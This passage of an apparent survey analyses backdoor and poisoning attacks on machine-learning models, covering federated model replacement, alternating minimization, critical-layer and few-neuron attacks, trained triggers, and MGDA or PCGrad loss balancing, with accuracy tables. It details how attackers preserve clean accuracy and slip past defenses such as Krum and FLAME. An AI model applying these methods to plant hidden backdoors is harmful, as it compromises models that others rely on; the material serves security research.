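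The previous section's hypothesis was that explicit preservation terms help most when clean data are scarce. The racing-stripe backdoor succeeded even though a dishonest participant typically holds only a small part of the training data. This is weak evidence that an attacker can preserve the main task without a special term for it, even with little clean data. The evidence is weak because the anomaly term may have contributed and the honest participants kept repairing the model. The pixel pattern needed far more clean images, which is more consistent with the hypothesis.

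### The submitted model and the shared model

The model that the attacker submits may perform the main task badly even when the shared model performs it well. In the one-weight example, the attacker submits 2.50, although the old shared model and the intended new one are both close to 0.50. A network in which every change is 100 times too large is unlikely to classify photographs correctly. Under the square rule, its clean loss would rise 10,000 times as much as that of X, although the approximation surely fails at such a distance.

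Nobody uses the submitted model to classify photographs, so its accuracy matters only if the server inspects individual submissions. Many federated systems prevent such inspection through secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that submissions with smaller scaling factors were more accurate on the main task, as expected, since those models are closer to G.

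Even honest participants submit inaccurate models. In a 100-round run on CIFAR-10 that started from a shared model with 91% accuracy, 28 of the 100 participants submitted a model with 10% accuracy at least once, which is no better than guessing. Their local data contained the ten classes in very unequal numbers, and they trained with a high learning rate. Averaging still produced a good shared model. Main-task accuracy for this kind of attack is therefore meaningful only when measured on the averaged model.

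### Timing and rare triggers

The attack is less effective early in training. The shared model is still learning patterns that all participants' data contain, such as frequent words and common shapes, so the honest updates point in similar directions and add up instead of canceling. They move the shared model away from the backdoored model X in the poisoned round and keep changing it quickly in the rounds that follow. Bagdasaryan and colleagues inserted the same word-prediction backdoor at different points in a run of 10,000 rounds. Backdoors inserted in the very early rounds soon faded, while those inserted after round 1,000 tended to last. Later work, including *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), starts from the same scaled update, and its results also depend on timing and participation.

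Rare triggers also help a backdoor last. If few users write the trigger phrase, honest training rarely changes the weights that encode the response to it. Honest training should also change the weights little in the low-curvature directions described in the previous section, so it should be slow to remove a backdoor that uses them.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured how the choice of words affects the size of the update. For "pasta from Astoria is delicious", the scaled update had a length of 53.3. Replacing "is" with the much rarer word "tastes" reduced the length to 26.7. Replacing "delicious" in the original sentence with "palatable", a word about a tenth as common, raised it to 89.5. The model evidently needs to change less to predict a common word after an unusual phrase than to predict an unusual word after a common phrase. A smaller change should usually do less damage to the main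 task too, but they measured only the size of the updates, not the clean accuracy of the resulting models.

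## Does the main task stay intact in later federated attacks?

Later experiments mostly confirm that a federated backdoor can leave the main task nearly intact, though not under all conditions. Accuracy losses range from almost nothing to 46 percentage points in the round of the attack. The largest losses occurred when participants held very different data and the attacker altered the whole model.

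### Training on the two tasks in turn

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack similar to model replacement, developed at about the same time as the work of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. The attacker wants the shared model to misclassify one particular picture, such as labeling a certain sandal as a sneaker. The attacker doesn't alter the picture, so the picture itself is the trigger. The paper measures success by the shared model's confidence in the wrong label.

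In the basic attack, the malicious participant trains only on that picture with the wrong label, then boosts its update by multiplying it by the number of participants. The training uses no clean data, so nothing in it protects the main task.

A second version adds two terms and minimizes

λ × target loss + clean loss + ρ × distance from past honest updates.

The target loss measures how far the model is from giving the chosen picture the wrong label. The boosting factor λ applies only to this loss. The clean loss is the standard training loss on the attacker's own clean data and is meant to preserve main-task performance. The distance term, weighted by ρ, compares the attacker's update with the average honest update from the previous round and is meant to evade detection.

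In **alternating minimization**, the attacker pursues the two aims in turn instead of adding them together. It trains briefly on the chosen picture and boosts that change, then trains on the clean loss and the distance term, and repeats. This lets the attacker spend more steps on whichever aim is harder to reach. Bhagoji and colleagues used ten steps on the clean loss and distance term for every step on the picture.

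The experiments used Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of clothing in ten classes. Ten participants held similar data, one of them was malicious, and the server used all ten updates in every round. Under the basic attack, the malicious participant's own model never came within 10% of the shared model's accuracy on clean validation images. With the two extra terms, it did so in 10 of 15 rounds, and with alternation, it stayed close in almost every round.

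That test applies only to the submitted model. The shared model became accurate even under the basic attack, probably because the attacker targeted only one picture while nine honest participants kept training on the main task.

The basic attack did lower the shared model's accuracy in a second experiment, in which a network predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Accuracy was 84.8% without an attack, about 80% under the basic attack and 84% with alternation. With alternation, the model still gave the wrong label with a confidence of about 0.7. The basic attack also lowered the shared model's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST when the attacker targeted ten pictures at once, and alternation again countered the loss.

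The clean loss mattered most when the server did not average updates. Krum, a defensive rule, instead uses the single update closest to its neighbors. Under the basic attack, Krum selected the malicious update in 34 of 40 rounds, and the shared model's accuracy became extremely low. With alternation, Krum selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds, and the shared model performed well. Averaging had evidently masked much of the damage from the basic attack.

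These comparisons don't show how much better a special objective preserves main-task performance than ordinary poisoning does, because the basic attack trains on no clean data, while ordinary poisoning always includes some. Bhagoji and colleagues tried ordinary poisoning without boosting, but even 1,000 copies of the mislabeled picture didn't change the shared model's answer, so there was no working backdoor to compare.

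Protecting the main task also slowed the attack down. The shared model's confidence in the wrong label rose as follows:

| Round | Basic attack | Alternating minimization |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

The delay was one or two rounds, which matters little to an attacker who takes part in every round but would matter more to one the server rarely selects. When the attacker also estimated the honest updates from the previous round and accounted for them, confidence at round 2 rose to 0.47 with alternation and 0.82 without it.

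With 100 participants, each held less data, and alternating minimization improved the submitted model's accuracy less. Bhagoji and colleagues attribute this to the attacker having too few clean examples. A loss on clean data can preserve accuracy only on the kinds of examples the attacker has.

### Boosting the whole update or only part of it

Bagdasaryan and colleagues scale up the attacker's whole update, including what the attacker learned from clean data. Bhagoji and colleagues scale up only the malicious part. They argue that scaling up the whole update harms the shared model's accuracy, and that model replacement doesn't work until the shared model has nearly converged. They give no measurements for either claim.

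A simplified calculation shows when the choice matters. Suppose there are ten participants and the attacker's update is the sum of a backdoor part b and a clean part c. Let h be the average of the nine honest updates. If the attacker multiplies the whole update by ten, the server's averaging moves the shared model by

b + c + 0.9h.

If the attacker multiplies only b by ten, the shared model moves by

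b + 0.1c + 0.9h.

Partial boosting gives the attacker's clean data the same weight as any other participant's, while full boosting gives them ten times that weight. Early in training, c and h are both large and point in similar directions, so full boosting moves the model almost twice as far on the main task as an honest round would. Late in training, if the attacker's data resemble everyone else's, c is small and the two methods give nearly the same result. This would explain why Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw so little damage when they attacked well-trained models.

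In both formulas, the backdoor part b reaches the shared model at full strength, so partial boosting doesn't help if b itself disturbs the main task, as it presumably did in the census experiment.

The two groups' results on early attacks also conflict less than their claims do. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a backdoor from a single early round soon faded. In Bhagoji and colleagues' ten-participant experiments, the attacker took part in every round and could keep renewing the backdoor. When the server instead picked 10 of 100 participants at random, the misclassification was absent after some rounds with only honest participants, although it was present at the end of training.

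More recent attackers who scale their updates still time them carefully. In *SADBA* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2025), several malicious participants coordinate their training and intensify it mainly after the shared model has converged, because too strong an attack in the early rounds makes the main task fail. Main-task accuracy still dipped when they inserted the backdoor, but it recovered over later rounds.

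### Uneven data

In real federated systems, participants often hold very different data. One phone might contain photographs of only two out of ten classes. Training on that phone improves the model on those two classes but can make it worse on the other eight, because the phone has no examples of them. Averaging across participants normally corrects this, because others have examples of the missing classes.

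Scaling removes that correction. In the calculation above, c stays large even late in training when the attacker's data are unrepresentative, and full boosting gives c ten times its normal weight. The shared model then acquires the backdoor but also fits the other participants' data poorly, as the attacker's own model does.

Two later studies found that scaling reduces main-task accuracy. *Curse or Redemption?* reports a loss at scaling factors of 5 and 10, which made the attack only slightly more successful. The results appear in a chart, so the exact loss is unclear. The study's other experiments often made half of the participants in a round malicious. If the scaling test did the same, a factor of 10 would have moved the shared model about five times as far as the attackers' own training did. Part of the loss could then come from overshooting the backdoored model rather than from replacing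 the shared model with it.

Shi, Ji and colleagues (2024) measured larger losses in *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems*. They compared an attack that alters the whole model with one that alters only a small set of neurons. In the second attack, the attacker chooses neurons that change little during normal training but respond to the trigger. The attacker then trains a local model on its own data as usual, freezes every other neuron, and trains the backdoor into the chosen ones. Restricting which weights can change helps keep the model close to the original.

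On two tasks with uneven data, the accuracy costs were:

| Task | Whole model altered | Few neurons altered |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the status of loans | 21.3 points | 4.3 points |
| Recognizing faces | 46.2 points | 21.4 points |

The face-recognition test was extreme because all the pictures of any one person belonged to a single participant, so the attacker had no clean examples of the people whose pictures others held. Altering fewer neurons reduced the loss by about 25 points, which supports the hypothesis that explicit preservation helps most when the attacker's clean data represent the main task badly. More than 21 points were still lost, and Shi and colleagues conclude that an attacker in this position can reduce the damage further only by making smaller changes over more rounds.

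The whole-model attack in these tests stands in for model replacement but isn't the original method. Shi and colleagues added two techniques that make the backdoor last longer, which could have increased the damage. But on a medical-imaging task with evenly distributed data, those techniques lowered accuracy by less than 1%, so they probably don't explain losses of 21 or 46 points.

Honest participants repaired much of the damage to main-task accuracy when enough training rounds remained after the attack. On the loan task, the few-neuron attack had lowered accuracy by less than 1.1 points by the end of training, and its success rate was 94%. Attacking close to the end of training left fewer rounds for repair, so the backdoor was stronger but the finished model was worse at the main task. An attacker who waits for convergence, as model replacement requires, therefore gets less of this repair.

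### Separating the attack's cost from the defense's

Many later attacks target servers that use a defensive rule instead of plain averaging. These rules can reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing defenses often mistake honest participants for attackers when data are uneven, so the shared model loses what it would have learned from those participants' data. Of the other defenses tested, the one closest to FedSurrogate in effectiveness wrongly flagged 31% to 32% of honest participants. FedSurrogate flagged fewer than 10%, and its accuracy was within 3 points of plain averaging.

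A gap of up to 3 points is larger than the drop in accuracy that many backdoors cause, so a fair comparison needs models with and without the backdoor, trained under the same rule. Few papers report the model without the backdoor. Where ordinary poisoning failed under the same rule, the resulting model's accuracy can be used instead, since that model has no working backdoor. However, failed poisoning may still lower accuracy slightly, in which case this comparison understates how much the successful attack reduces accuracy.

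### Changing only a few layers

Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* that a backdoor often depends on a small part of the network. They trained one copy of a model on clean data and another on poisoned data, then swapped layers between them. In a five-layer network, moving a single layer from the poisoned copy into the clean one transferred the backdoor. In ResNet-18, a backdoor with a fixed trigger pattern needed about 9% of the layers, while one with a trigger generated separately for each image needed 41%.

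Their attacker submits a model in which only these critical layers come from the poisoned copy. The other layers are averaged from models that the malicious participants trained on clean data, so most of the submission resembles an honest contribution. Each round included one malicious participant and nine honest ones.

Under plain averaging, this gives a direct comparison with ordinary poisoning on CIFAR-10:

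| Network and data | Ordinary poisoning: accuracy (attack success) | Critical layers only: accuracy (attack success) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19, even | 83.86% (73%) | 84.16% (94%) |
| ResNet-18, even | 80.38% (70%) | 80.27% (95%) |
| VGG19, uneven | 78.89% (75%) | 79.95% (84%) |
| ResNet-18, uneven | 77.58% (71%) | 77.89% (89%) |

The layer-limited attack was more successful in every case. Its accuracy was nearly the same or slightly higher, with the largest advantage, 1.06 points, on uneven data. This weakly supports the hypothesis, because the differences are small and come from only two networks. Zhuang and colleagues did not report a run without an attack, so the table does not show how much either attack lowered accuracy.

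FLAME, a defense that discards suspicious updates and adds noise to the model, almost completely blocked ordinary poisoning when data was evenly distributed, leaving an attack success rate of about 3%. Accuracy in that case is therefore a useful baseline for the layer-limited attack. VGG19's accuracy was 79.86% under ordinary poisoning and 75.42% under the layer-limited attack, a drop of 4.4 points. ResNet-18's accuracy dropped by 2.9 points. These results contradict the paper's general claim that the attack does not reduce main-task accuracy, although a smaller network on Fashion-MNIST showed no loss under FLAME.

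Some of this loss may have come from FLAME rejecting more honest updates, rather than from the backdoor interfering with the main task. When FLAME accepted the malicious updates, it also accepted fewer honest ones (56% instead of 69% for VGG19), so the shared model learned from less data from honest clients. Any such loss is still a consequence of the attack, but it wouldn't occur under plain averaging.

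### Training the trigger

An attacker can also adapt the trigger to the model. If the shared model already tends to misclassify inputs with a certain trigger, the backdoor requires smaller weight changes, so loss on clean inputs should rise less. Attackers outside federated learning also train triggers (see the next section).

In *IBA*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues used a second neural network to generate a faint alteration for each image. The attacker first trains this generator to fool its local model, then trains the local model on clean and altered images. The clean loss and the backdoor loss each have a weight of 0.5, so this part of the objective is ordinary poisoning. One malicious participant took part in every tenth round.

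In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the trigger to change the model's output on an image as much as possible. Their method, EDBA, aims to separate the backdoor from the main task so that honest training on the main task does not erase the backdoor. It also penalizes distance from the shared model's weights, mainly to evade detection.

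The table below compares accuracy with and without a working backdoor under the same rule. The reference runs for Nguyen and colleagues had no attack, and in the other reference runs ordinary poisoning failed. The Neurotoxin attack changes only weights that honest participants rarely update, and A3FL is another attack that trains its trigger.

| Experiment and server's rule | Attack | Reference accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy cost | Attack success rate |
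|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, CIFAR-10, averaging | IBA | 84.71% | 84.49% | 0.22 | 87% |
| Same, MNIST digits | IBA | 99.74% | 98.11% | 1.63 | 99% |
| Same, Tiny ImageNet | IBA | 65.15% | 64.36% | 0.79 | 94% |
| Wang and colleagues, averaging | EDBA | 93.46% | 93.18% | 0.28 | 100% |
| Same | A3FL | 93.46% | 93.43% | 0.03 | 100% |
| Same | Neurotoxin | 93.46% | 92.95% | 0.51 | 95% |
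| Same | Scaling by 10 | 93.46% | 92.35% | 1.11 | 100% |
| Same | IBA | 93.46% | 88.66% | 4.80 | 99% |
| Zhuang and colleagues, VGG19, FLAME | Critical layers | 79.86% | 75.42% | 4.44 | 83% |
| Same, ResNet-18 | Critical layers | 78.77% | 75.85% | 2.92 | 89% |

In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, scaling lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points more than EDBA did at the same attack success rate. EDBA also did well under defensive rules such as FLAME, where its accuracy was 93.59%, compared with 93.84% for ordinary poisoning, which failed. That quarter-point difference could easily come from chance, since the report gives no spread across repeated runs.

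Comparing accuracy under Krum with accuracy under other rules can be misleading, because Krum's results vary so much with the updates it adopts. EDBA's accuracy was 89.98% under Krum, about 3 points lower than under averaging, while ordinary poisoning left Krum's model at only 43.79%, with an attack success rate of 23%. Neither accuracy figure is good evidence of how much a backdoor harms the main task.

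The figures for IBA differ most. Nguyen and colleagues measured an accuracy drop of 0.22 points on CIFAR-10, while tests by Wang and colleagues imply a drop of 4.80 points. The training setups clearly differed, since the reference accuracies are almost 9 points apart, and researchers may tune their own attack more carefully than a rival's.

On MNIST, a small accuracy drop of 1.63 points raises the error rate from 0.26% to 1.89%, about seven times as many mistakes. However, in a separate set of results, Nguyen and colleagues report 99.98% accuracy for IBA on MNIST without a defense. If that figure is right, the attack did not reduce accuracy on that task.

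## Can the two objectives be balanced automatically?

An attacker who controls the loss can let an algorithm choose new coefficients for the main-task and backdoor losses at every training step. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov gained 1.6 points of clean accuracy this way over fixed, equal coefficients, in the one experiment where they compared the two. Results from a later attack suggest that the coefficients matter much less when training runs long enough.

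### Why fixed coefficients can fail

An attacker who fixes the coefficient of the backdoor loss in advance may set it too low for the model to learn the backdoor, or so high that main-task performance drops. The right value depends on the data and the model, which an attacker who only supplies code never sees. Other attackers can search for a good value, but Sener and Koltun (2018) point out in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* that such searches take a lot of computation.

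A weighted sum can also miss a good compromise whatever its coefficients. Suppose training could produce three models, with these losses:

- Model A has a clean loss of 0 and a backdoor loss of 1.
- Model B has a clean loss of 1 and a backdoor loss of 0.
- Model C has a loss of 0.6 on both.

Suppose model A has a clean loss of 0 and a backdoor loss of 1, model B has the reverse, and model C has 0.6 for both. If the clean loss has coefficient w and the backdoor loss 1 − w, the weighted sums for A, B and C are 1 − w, w and 0.6. Either w or 1 − w is always 0.5 or less, so model C never has the lowest sum, even if the attacker would prefer it.

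Sener and Koltun conclude that a weighted sum makes sense only when the tasks don't compete, meaning that one set of network weights works well for all of them. The main task and the backdoor task conflict on triggered inputs, but with an artificial trigger the clean loss never includes those inputs. A model with enough spare capacity could then bring both losses close to zero, and any positive coefficients would give roughly the same result. Fixed coefficients should therefore work worst when the model has little spare capacity, when the trigger occurs naturally, or when training stops early.

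### How the algorithm chooses coefficients

Jean-Antoine Désidéri published the **Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm** (MGDA) in 2012, and Sener and Koltun adapted it to deep networks. At each step, MGDA computes a separate gradient for each loss. It then finds the non-negative coefficients, summing to one, that make the combined gradient as short as possible.

With two tasks, let g₁ be the gradient of the clean loss and g₂ that of the backdoor loss. The algorithm minimizes

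|a·g₁ + (1 − a)·g₂|², with a between 0 and 1.

Setting the derivative to zero gives

a = (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / |g₁ − g₂|².

If this comes out below 0 or above 1, the algorithm uses 0 or 1 instead.

Suppose the clean loss has gradient g₁ = (1, 0) and the backdoor loss has gradient g₂ = (0, 2). Then g₂ − g₁ = (−1, 2), so the numerator is 4 and the denominator is 5. The clean loss gets a coefficient of 0.8 and the backdoor loss gets 0.2, which makes the combined gradient (0.8, 0.4). A small step of size s against this gradient lowers the clean loss by 0.8s and the backdoor loss by 2 × 0.4s, which is also 0.8s. Equal coefficients would give a combined gradient of (0.5, 1), which lowers the clean loss by only 0.5s and the backdoor loss by 2s.

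The two improvements are equal because the shortest combination is perpendicular to the line between g₁ and g₂. They can differ when the algorithm clips the coefficient to 0 or 1. If g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (3, 0), the formula gives 1.5, which is clipped to 1, so all the weight goes to the clean loss. The step lowers the backdoor loss three times as fast as the clean loss, because g₂ points the same way as g₁ and is three times as long.

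*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) equivalently describes MGDA as choosing, among all steps of limited length, the one that makes the smallest improvement across tasks as large as possible. MGDA therefore gives the main task no special priority and protects clean accuracy only by avoiding steps that would raise the clean loss.

The method is sensitive to the length of the gradients. *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026), which applies it to language models with several training goals, notes that the method often gives too much priority to objectives with small gradients. An attacker who starts from a well-trained classifier faces this problem because the clean gradient is already small. If the clean gradient is g₁ = (0.01, 0) and the backdoor gradient is g₂ = (0, 2), the clean loss gets a coefficient of about 0.99998 and the backdoor is learned extremely slowly. A common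 remedy is to scale both gradients to length one first, which gives each loss a coefficient of 0.5 in this example. But scaling discards the information that one task is nearly learned and the other is not.

*A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) offers another remedy, which caps how much any one gradient can contribute. In a federated test with ten participants, an attacker submitted a noisy, reversed copy of one participant's gradient. The capped version was much more accurate than standard MGDA under this attack, and about as accurate when there was no attack.

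### Where the algorithm stops

MGDA stops at a point where the shortest combined gradient is zero. Such a point is **Pareto-stationary**, which means the gradients show no direction that would lower both losses. A model is **Pareto-optimal** if no other model does better on one loss without doing worse on the other. Sener and Koltun note that every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto-stationary, but not the other way around.

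Neither property guarantees that the main task loses no accuracy. Suppose a network has a single weight w, a clean loss of w² and a backdoor loss of (w − 1)². For every w between 0 and 1, lowering one loss raises the other, so all these values are Pareto-stationary and, in this case, also Pareto-optimal. At w = 0 the main task is perfect and the backdoor is absent, while at w = 1 the backdoor is perfect and the clean loss has risen to 1. With small steps, MGDA stops at 0 if it starts from w = −1 but at 1 if it starts from w = 2, so the starting point determines how much main-task performance the model loses.

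If the algorithm started at w = 0, it would never move. A perfectly trained clean model is already Pareto-stationary because its clean gradient is zero, so MGDA, applied strictly, could not add a backdoor to it. In practice, training estimates each gradient from a small batch, and these estimates are rarely zero.

### Results of the malicious-code attack

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's code creates triggered examples while the model trains. It replaces the normal (clean) loss with a weighted sum of that loss and the backdoor loss, using MGDA to set the coefficients. Only this method of setting the coefficients is new.

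The largest experiments used ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The backdoor made a ResNet-18 network label any picture with a trigger as a hen. The three triggers were a nine-pixel pattern, a single pixel and a toy figure placed in the scene.

| Main task | Trigger | Accuracy without backdoor | Accuracy with backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
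| ImageNet, trained in full | Pixel pattern | 65.3% | 65.3% | 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | Pixel pattern | 69.1% | 69.1% | 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | Single pixel | 69.1% | 68.9% | 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | Toy figure | 69.1% | 68.7% | 99% |
| Counting faces | Single pixel | 87.3% | 86.9% | 62% |
| Judging film reviews | "Ed Wood" | 91.4% | 91.3% | 98% |

The largest drop in accuracy is 0.4 points, which is small enough that sampling error matters. In the full ImageNet run, the attack began only after the loss had fallen below a threshold, so the network had already learned much of the main task.

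The baseline for the fine-tuned ImageNet models is the downloaded model, which did not receive the five passes of fine-tuning that the backdoored models did. If fine-tuning without the backdoor would have raised accuracy, these figures understate the accuracy lost to the backdoor. The full training run avoids this problem because it compares two models trained from scratch.

The face-counting model had the most demanding backdoor. Its main task was to count the people in a photograph, but when the trigger was present, it had to report which of four chosen people appeared, if any. It did this correctly 62% of the time, compared with 4% for a model without the backdoor. Main-task accuracy fell by 0.4 points, or about ten of the 2,444 test photographs, even though the backdoor required the model to recognize individual faces instead of always giving the same answer.

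These six runs show that an attack using MGDA can reduce accuracy only slightly, but none was repeated with other coefficients, so we can't conclude that MGDA is the reason the reduction is small.

### The comparison with fixed coefficients

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov made that comparison on a different task, reading two-digit numbers. They placed pairs of handwritten digits side by side to make 60,000 images and trained a small network for ten passes through the data. One trigger made the network add the two digits and another made it multiply them. An image of 73 should give 73 normally, 10 with the first trigger and 21 with the second.

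| Training | Main task | Multiplying | Adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 95.76% | 0.99% | 9.59% |
| Fixed, equal coefficients | 94.48% | 94.03% | 93.13% |
| MGDA | 96.04% | 95.47% | 95.17% |

Fixed coefficients lowered accuracy by 1.28 points. With MGDA, the backdoored model was 0.28 points more accurate than the model without a backdoor. That gain could be chance, or the backdoor tasks may have helped, since a network must recognize both digits before it can add or multiply them.

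Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov write that MGDA improved main-task accuracy by at least 3%, but the gain in their table is 1.56 points, or 1.7% relative to the original accuracy. The table's other gains, 1.44 points on multiplying and 2.04 on adding, are also below 3%.

MGDA did better than equal coefficients on all three tasks, which suggests that a bad balance between the tasks was not the only problem. If training with fixed coefficients had reached the lowest possible weighted loss, no other model could have had a lower loss on every task. The fixed-coefficient run had probably not reached that minimum after ten passes through the data, or had settled in a poor local minimum. It could also have fitted the training data as well as MGDA did but done worse on new images. MGDA's advantage here may therefore be mostly faster or more reliable training.

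The test also included only one set of fixed coefficients, one third for each loss. An attacker who can repeat the training would try others, perhaps with more weight on the main task, and could close some of the gap.

### The comparison with ordinary poisoning

In the same experiment, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared MGDA with ordinary poisoning, in which a fixed fraction of each batch carries a trigger. They report that MGDA outperformed every fraction they tested. They show the results only in a chart of main-task accuracy against the average accuracy of the two backdoors.

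This is close to the comparison needed to measure how much accuracy an attacker preserves by optimizing for it. However, the two methods may not have received the same amount of training. Ordinary poisoning replaces some of the clean images in a batch with triggered ones. The MGDA attack, as described, computes the clean loss on the batch and then further losses on triggered copies. If so, it learns from more images per step, which could explain part of its advantage.

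MGDA also needs more computation. Normal training makes one forward pass per batch to compute the outputs and one backward pass to compute the gradients. With two losses, the attack adds one forward pass and two backward passes to every batch it changes. Sener and Koltun found a shortcut that needs only one backward pass for all tasks, but it is designed for networks with a separate output layer for each task, whereas a backdoored classifier has a single output layer for both tasks.

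Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tried a version on film reviews that required less computation, changing only a tenth of the batches and replacing half the examples in each. Across several training settings, accuracy ranged from 90.7% to 91.4% without the attack and from 90.4% to 91.2% with it. The attack thus lowered accuracy by about 0.2 or 0.3 points, even though it discarded 5% of the clean examples.

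### Other attacks that balance gradients

Yao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *SPBA*, used MGDA to put several backdoors into speech classifiers. The triggers were features of the speaker's voice, such as an angry tone. The objective had one clean loss plus one backdoor loss per trigger, with three or five triggers. For comparison, they also trained models on the plain sum of these losses. The plain sum needed 250 to 350 poisoned recordings per trigger to reach its best attack success rate, while MGDA needed 90 to 130 and reached a higher one. Using less poisoned data could help the main task indirectly, because fewer clean recordings have to be replaced.

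The choice of trigger also affected clean accuracy in these experiments. Earlier attacks that added noise or distorted the recordings lowered clean accuracy by more than 1 point, while attacks that changed the pitch or the voice lowered it by less.

MGDA did not prevent a drop in main-task performance in object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in a picture. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Detector Collapse*, used it to balance the normal detection loss against two kinds of backdoor. One floods the picture with false detections, and the other makes the detector miss every object. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, a standard measure from 0 to 100 of how well a detector identifies and locates objects.

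| Detector and dataset | No attack | False detections (MGDA) | Disappearing objects (MGDA) | Best of the attacks without MGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, MS-COCO | 37.4 | 35.8 | 36.0 | 36.2 |
| YOLOv5, MS-COCO | 35.3 | 34.5 | 34.1 | 35.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 49.8 | 47.9 | 48.2 | 48.9 |
| YOLOv5, VOC | 52.7 | 50.4 | 50.1 | 51.6 |

The MGDA attacks lost between 0.8 and 2.6 points on clean images. In all four settings, at least one attack without MGDA lost less, but those attacks had much weaker backdoors. With the trigger present, the false-detection attack reduced Faster R-CNN's score on MS-COCO to 0.4, while the attack that best preserved the clean score left it at 17.0. The experiments varied the parts of the backdoor loss but never replaced MGDA with fixed coefficients, so they cannot show whether MGDA reduced the drop in clean performance.

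Another method, Projecting Conflicting Gradients (PCGrad), changes the gradients themselves. When two gradients point in partly opposite directions, it removes the opposing part. For example, if the clean gradient is (1, 0) and the backdoor gradient is (−1, 1), PCGrad changes the backdoor gradient to (0, 1). A small step against this new gradient lowers the backdoor loss and, to a first approximation, leaves the clean loss unchanged. In *Pmeta-TLA*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) used PCGrad to train a speech classifier on its clean task and several backdoors at once. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) applies PCGrad to a different conflict, between making a backdoor work and being able to remove it later.

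*ATAAT* (2026) has a similar aim for models that control robots. Its objective minimizes the backdoor loss while keeping the backdoor gradient perpendicular to the clean one. This is meant to protect the backdoor, which the stronger clean gradients would otherwise cancel out.

All these methods rely on the current gradients, so at first they can do little for a well-trained model, whose clean gradient is close to zero. In the two-weight example from the second section, PCGrad would leave the first step unchanged, so the step would still go in the direction that does 25 times as much damage as necessary.

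### Training the trigger and the model together

Attackers who control the whole training process have also trained the trigger, as the federated attacks in the previous section did.

Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, studied an attacker who wants one particular picture misclassified and may alter the picture, the model or both. The attacker minimizes

attack loss + λ × change to the picture + ν × effect on other inputs.

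The last term, the clean term, measures how much the model's outputs on other pictures differ from those of the original model. In practice, Pang and colleagues approximated it by retraining on the original training data mixed with copies of the altered picture. The explicit preservation term therefore became ordinary poisoning with a picture that changes during training.

They first measured how much accuracy was lost when they changed only the model. To make it misclassify one unaltered picture with 90% confidence, they had to accept an average accuracy drop of 0.12 points on CIFAR-10, 0.27 on traffic signs, 1.62 on skin lesions and 3.83 on a 20-class subset of ImageNet. Their formula counts every other picture whose classification changed, including any that changed from wrong to right, so the true drop may be smaller.

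Allowing a slight change to the picture reduced this damage considerably. On traffic signs, the damage fell by about 48% with a change one-twentieth the size needed to attack the unmodified model.

Pang and colleagues explain this with geometry. To change the answer for an unaltered picture, training must push the boundary between two classes outward into a bulge that encloses the picture. Any other inputs inside the bulge change class too. If the attacker moves the picture part of the way toward the boundary, the bulge can be shallower. They model the bulge as a cap cut from a sphere in d dimensions. The volume of a shallow cap is proportional to its height raised to the power (d + 1)/2, so in 50 dimensions, a cap 5% lower has about 27% of the volume. They prove that in this model the proportional reduction in volume is always larger than the proportional change to the picture. Real boundaries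 aren't spherical, but the calculation shows why a small adjustment to the trigger can preserve a lot of accuracy.

They then applied the method to a full backdoor, with a trigger that works on any picture, and compared it with TrojanNN, an attack that designs its trigger first and retrains the model afterward. At one trigger size and transparency, joint training raised the attack success rate on traffic signs by 39 points. These comparisons concern the trigger's strength and visibility, so they don't show whether joint training also improved clean accuracy.

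Some later attacks state the loss on clean inputs more directly. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), an attack on malware classifiers, adapts Pang and colleagues' alternating method and adds this loss as a separate term. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) trains a trigger generator that can target any class and a classifier that minimizes a weighted sum of the clean and backdoor losses. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) instead searches for a trigger by repeatedly varying candidates and keeping the best ones. It uses clean data only in ordinary training on a mixture of clean and poisoned images.

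### LIRA and the choice of coefficients

Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, trained one network to add a nearly invisible alteration to each image and another to classify the images. The classifier minimizes

α × clean loss + β × backdoor loss,

with both coefficients fixed at 0.5. The trigger network minimizes only the backdoor loss, within a limit on how much it may change any pixel.

The backdoored classifiers matched the clean accuracy of the reference models on MNIST digits (99%), CIFAR-10 (94%) and traffic signs (99%), and reached 58% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 57% for the reference model. The attack success rate was 100% on all four datasets. Doan and colleagues rounded to whole percentages, so a drop in accuracy of several tenths of a point would not show. WaNet, an attack that slightly warps images in a way chosen before training, had the same clean accuracies as the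 reference models. Learning the trigger therefore made little visible difference to main-task accuracy.

Training both networks at once meant the classifier had to adjust each time the trigger changed, which could make it worse on clean images. On every dataset except MNIST, clean accuracy stayed below that of a normal classifier. Doan and colleagues solved this by freezing the trigger after 50 passes through the data and training only the classifier for the remaining 950. This second stage restored the lost accuracy without changing the two losses or their coefficients.

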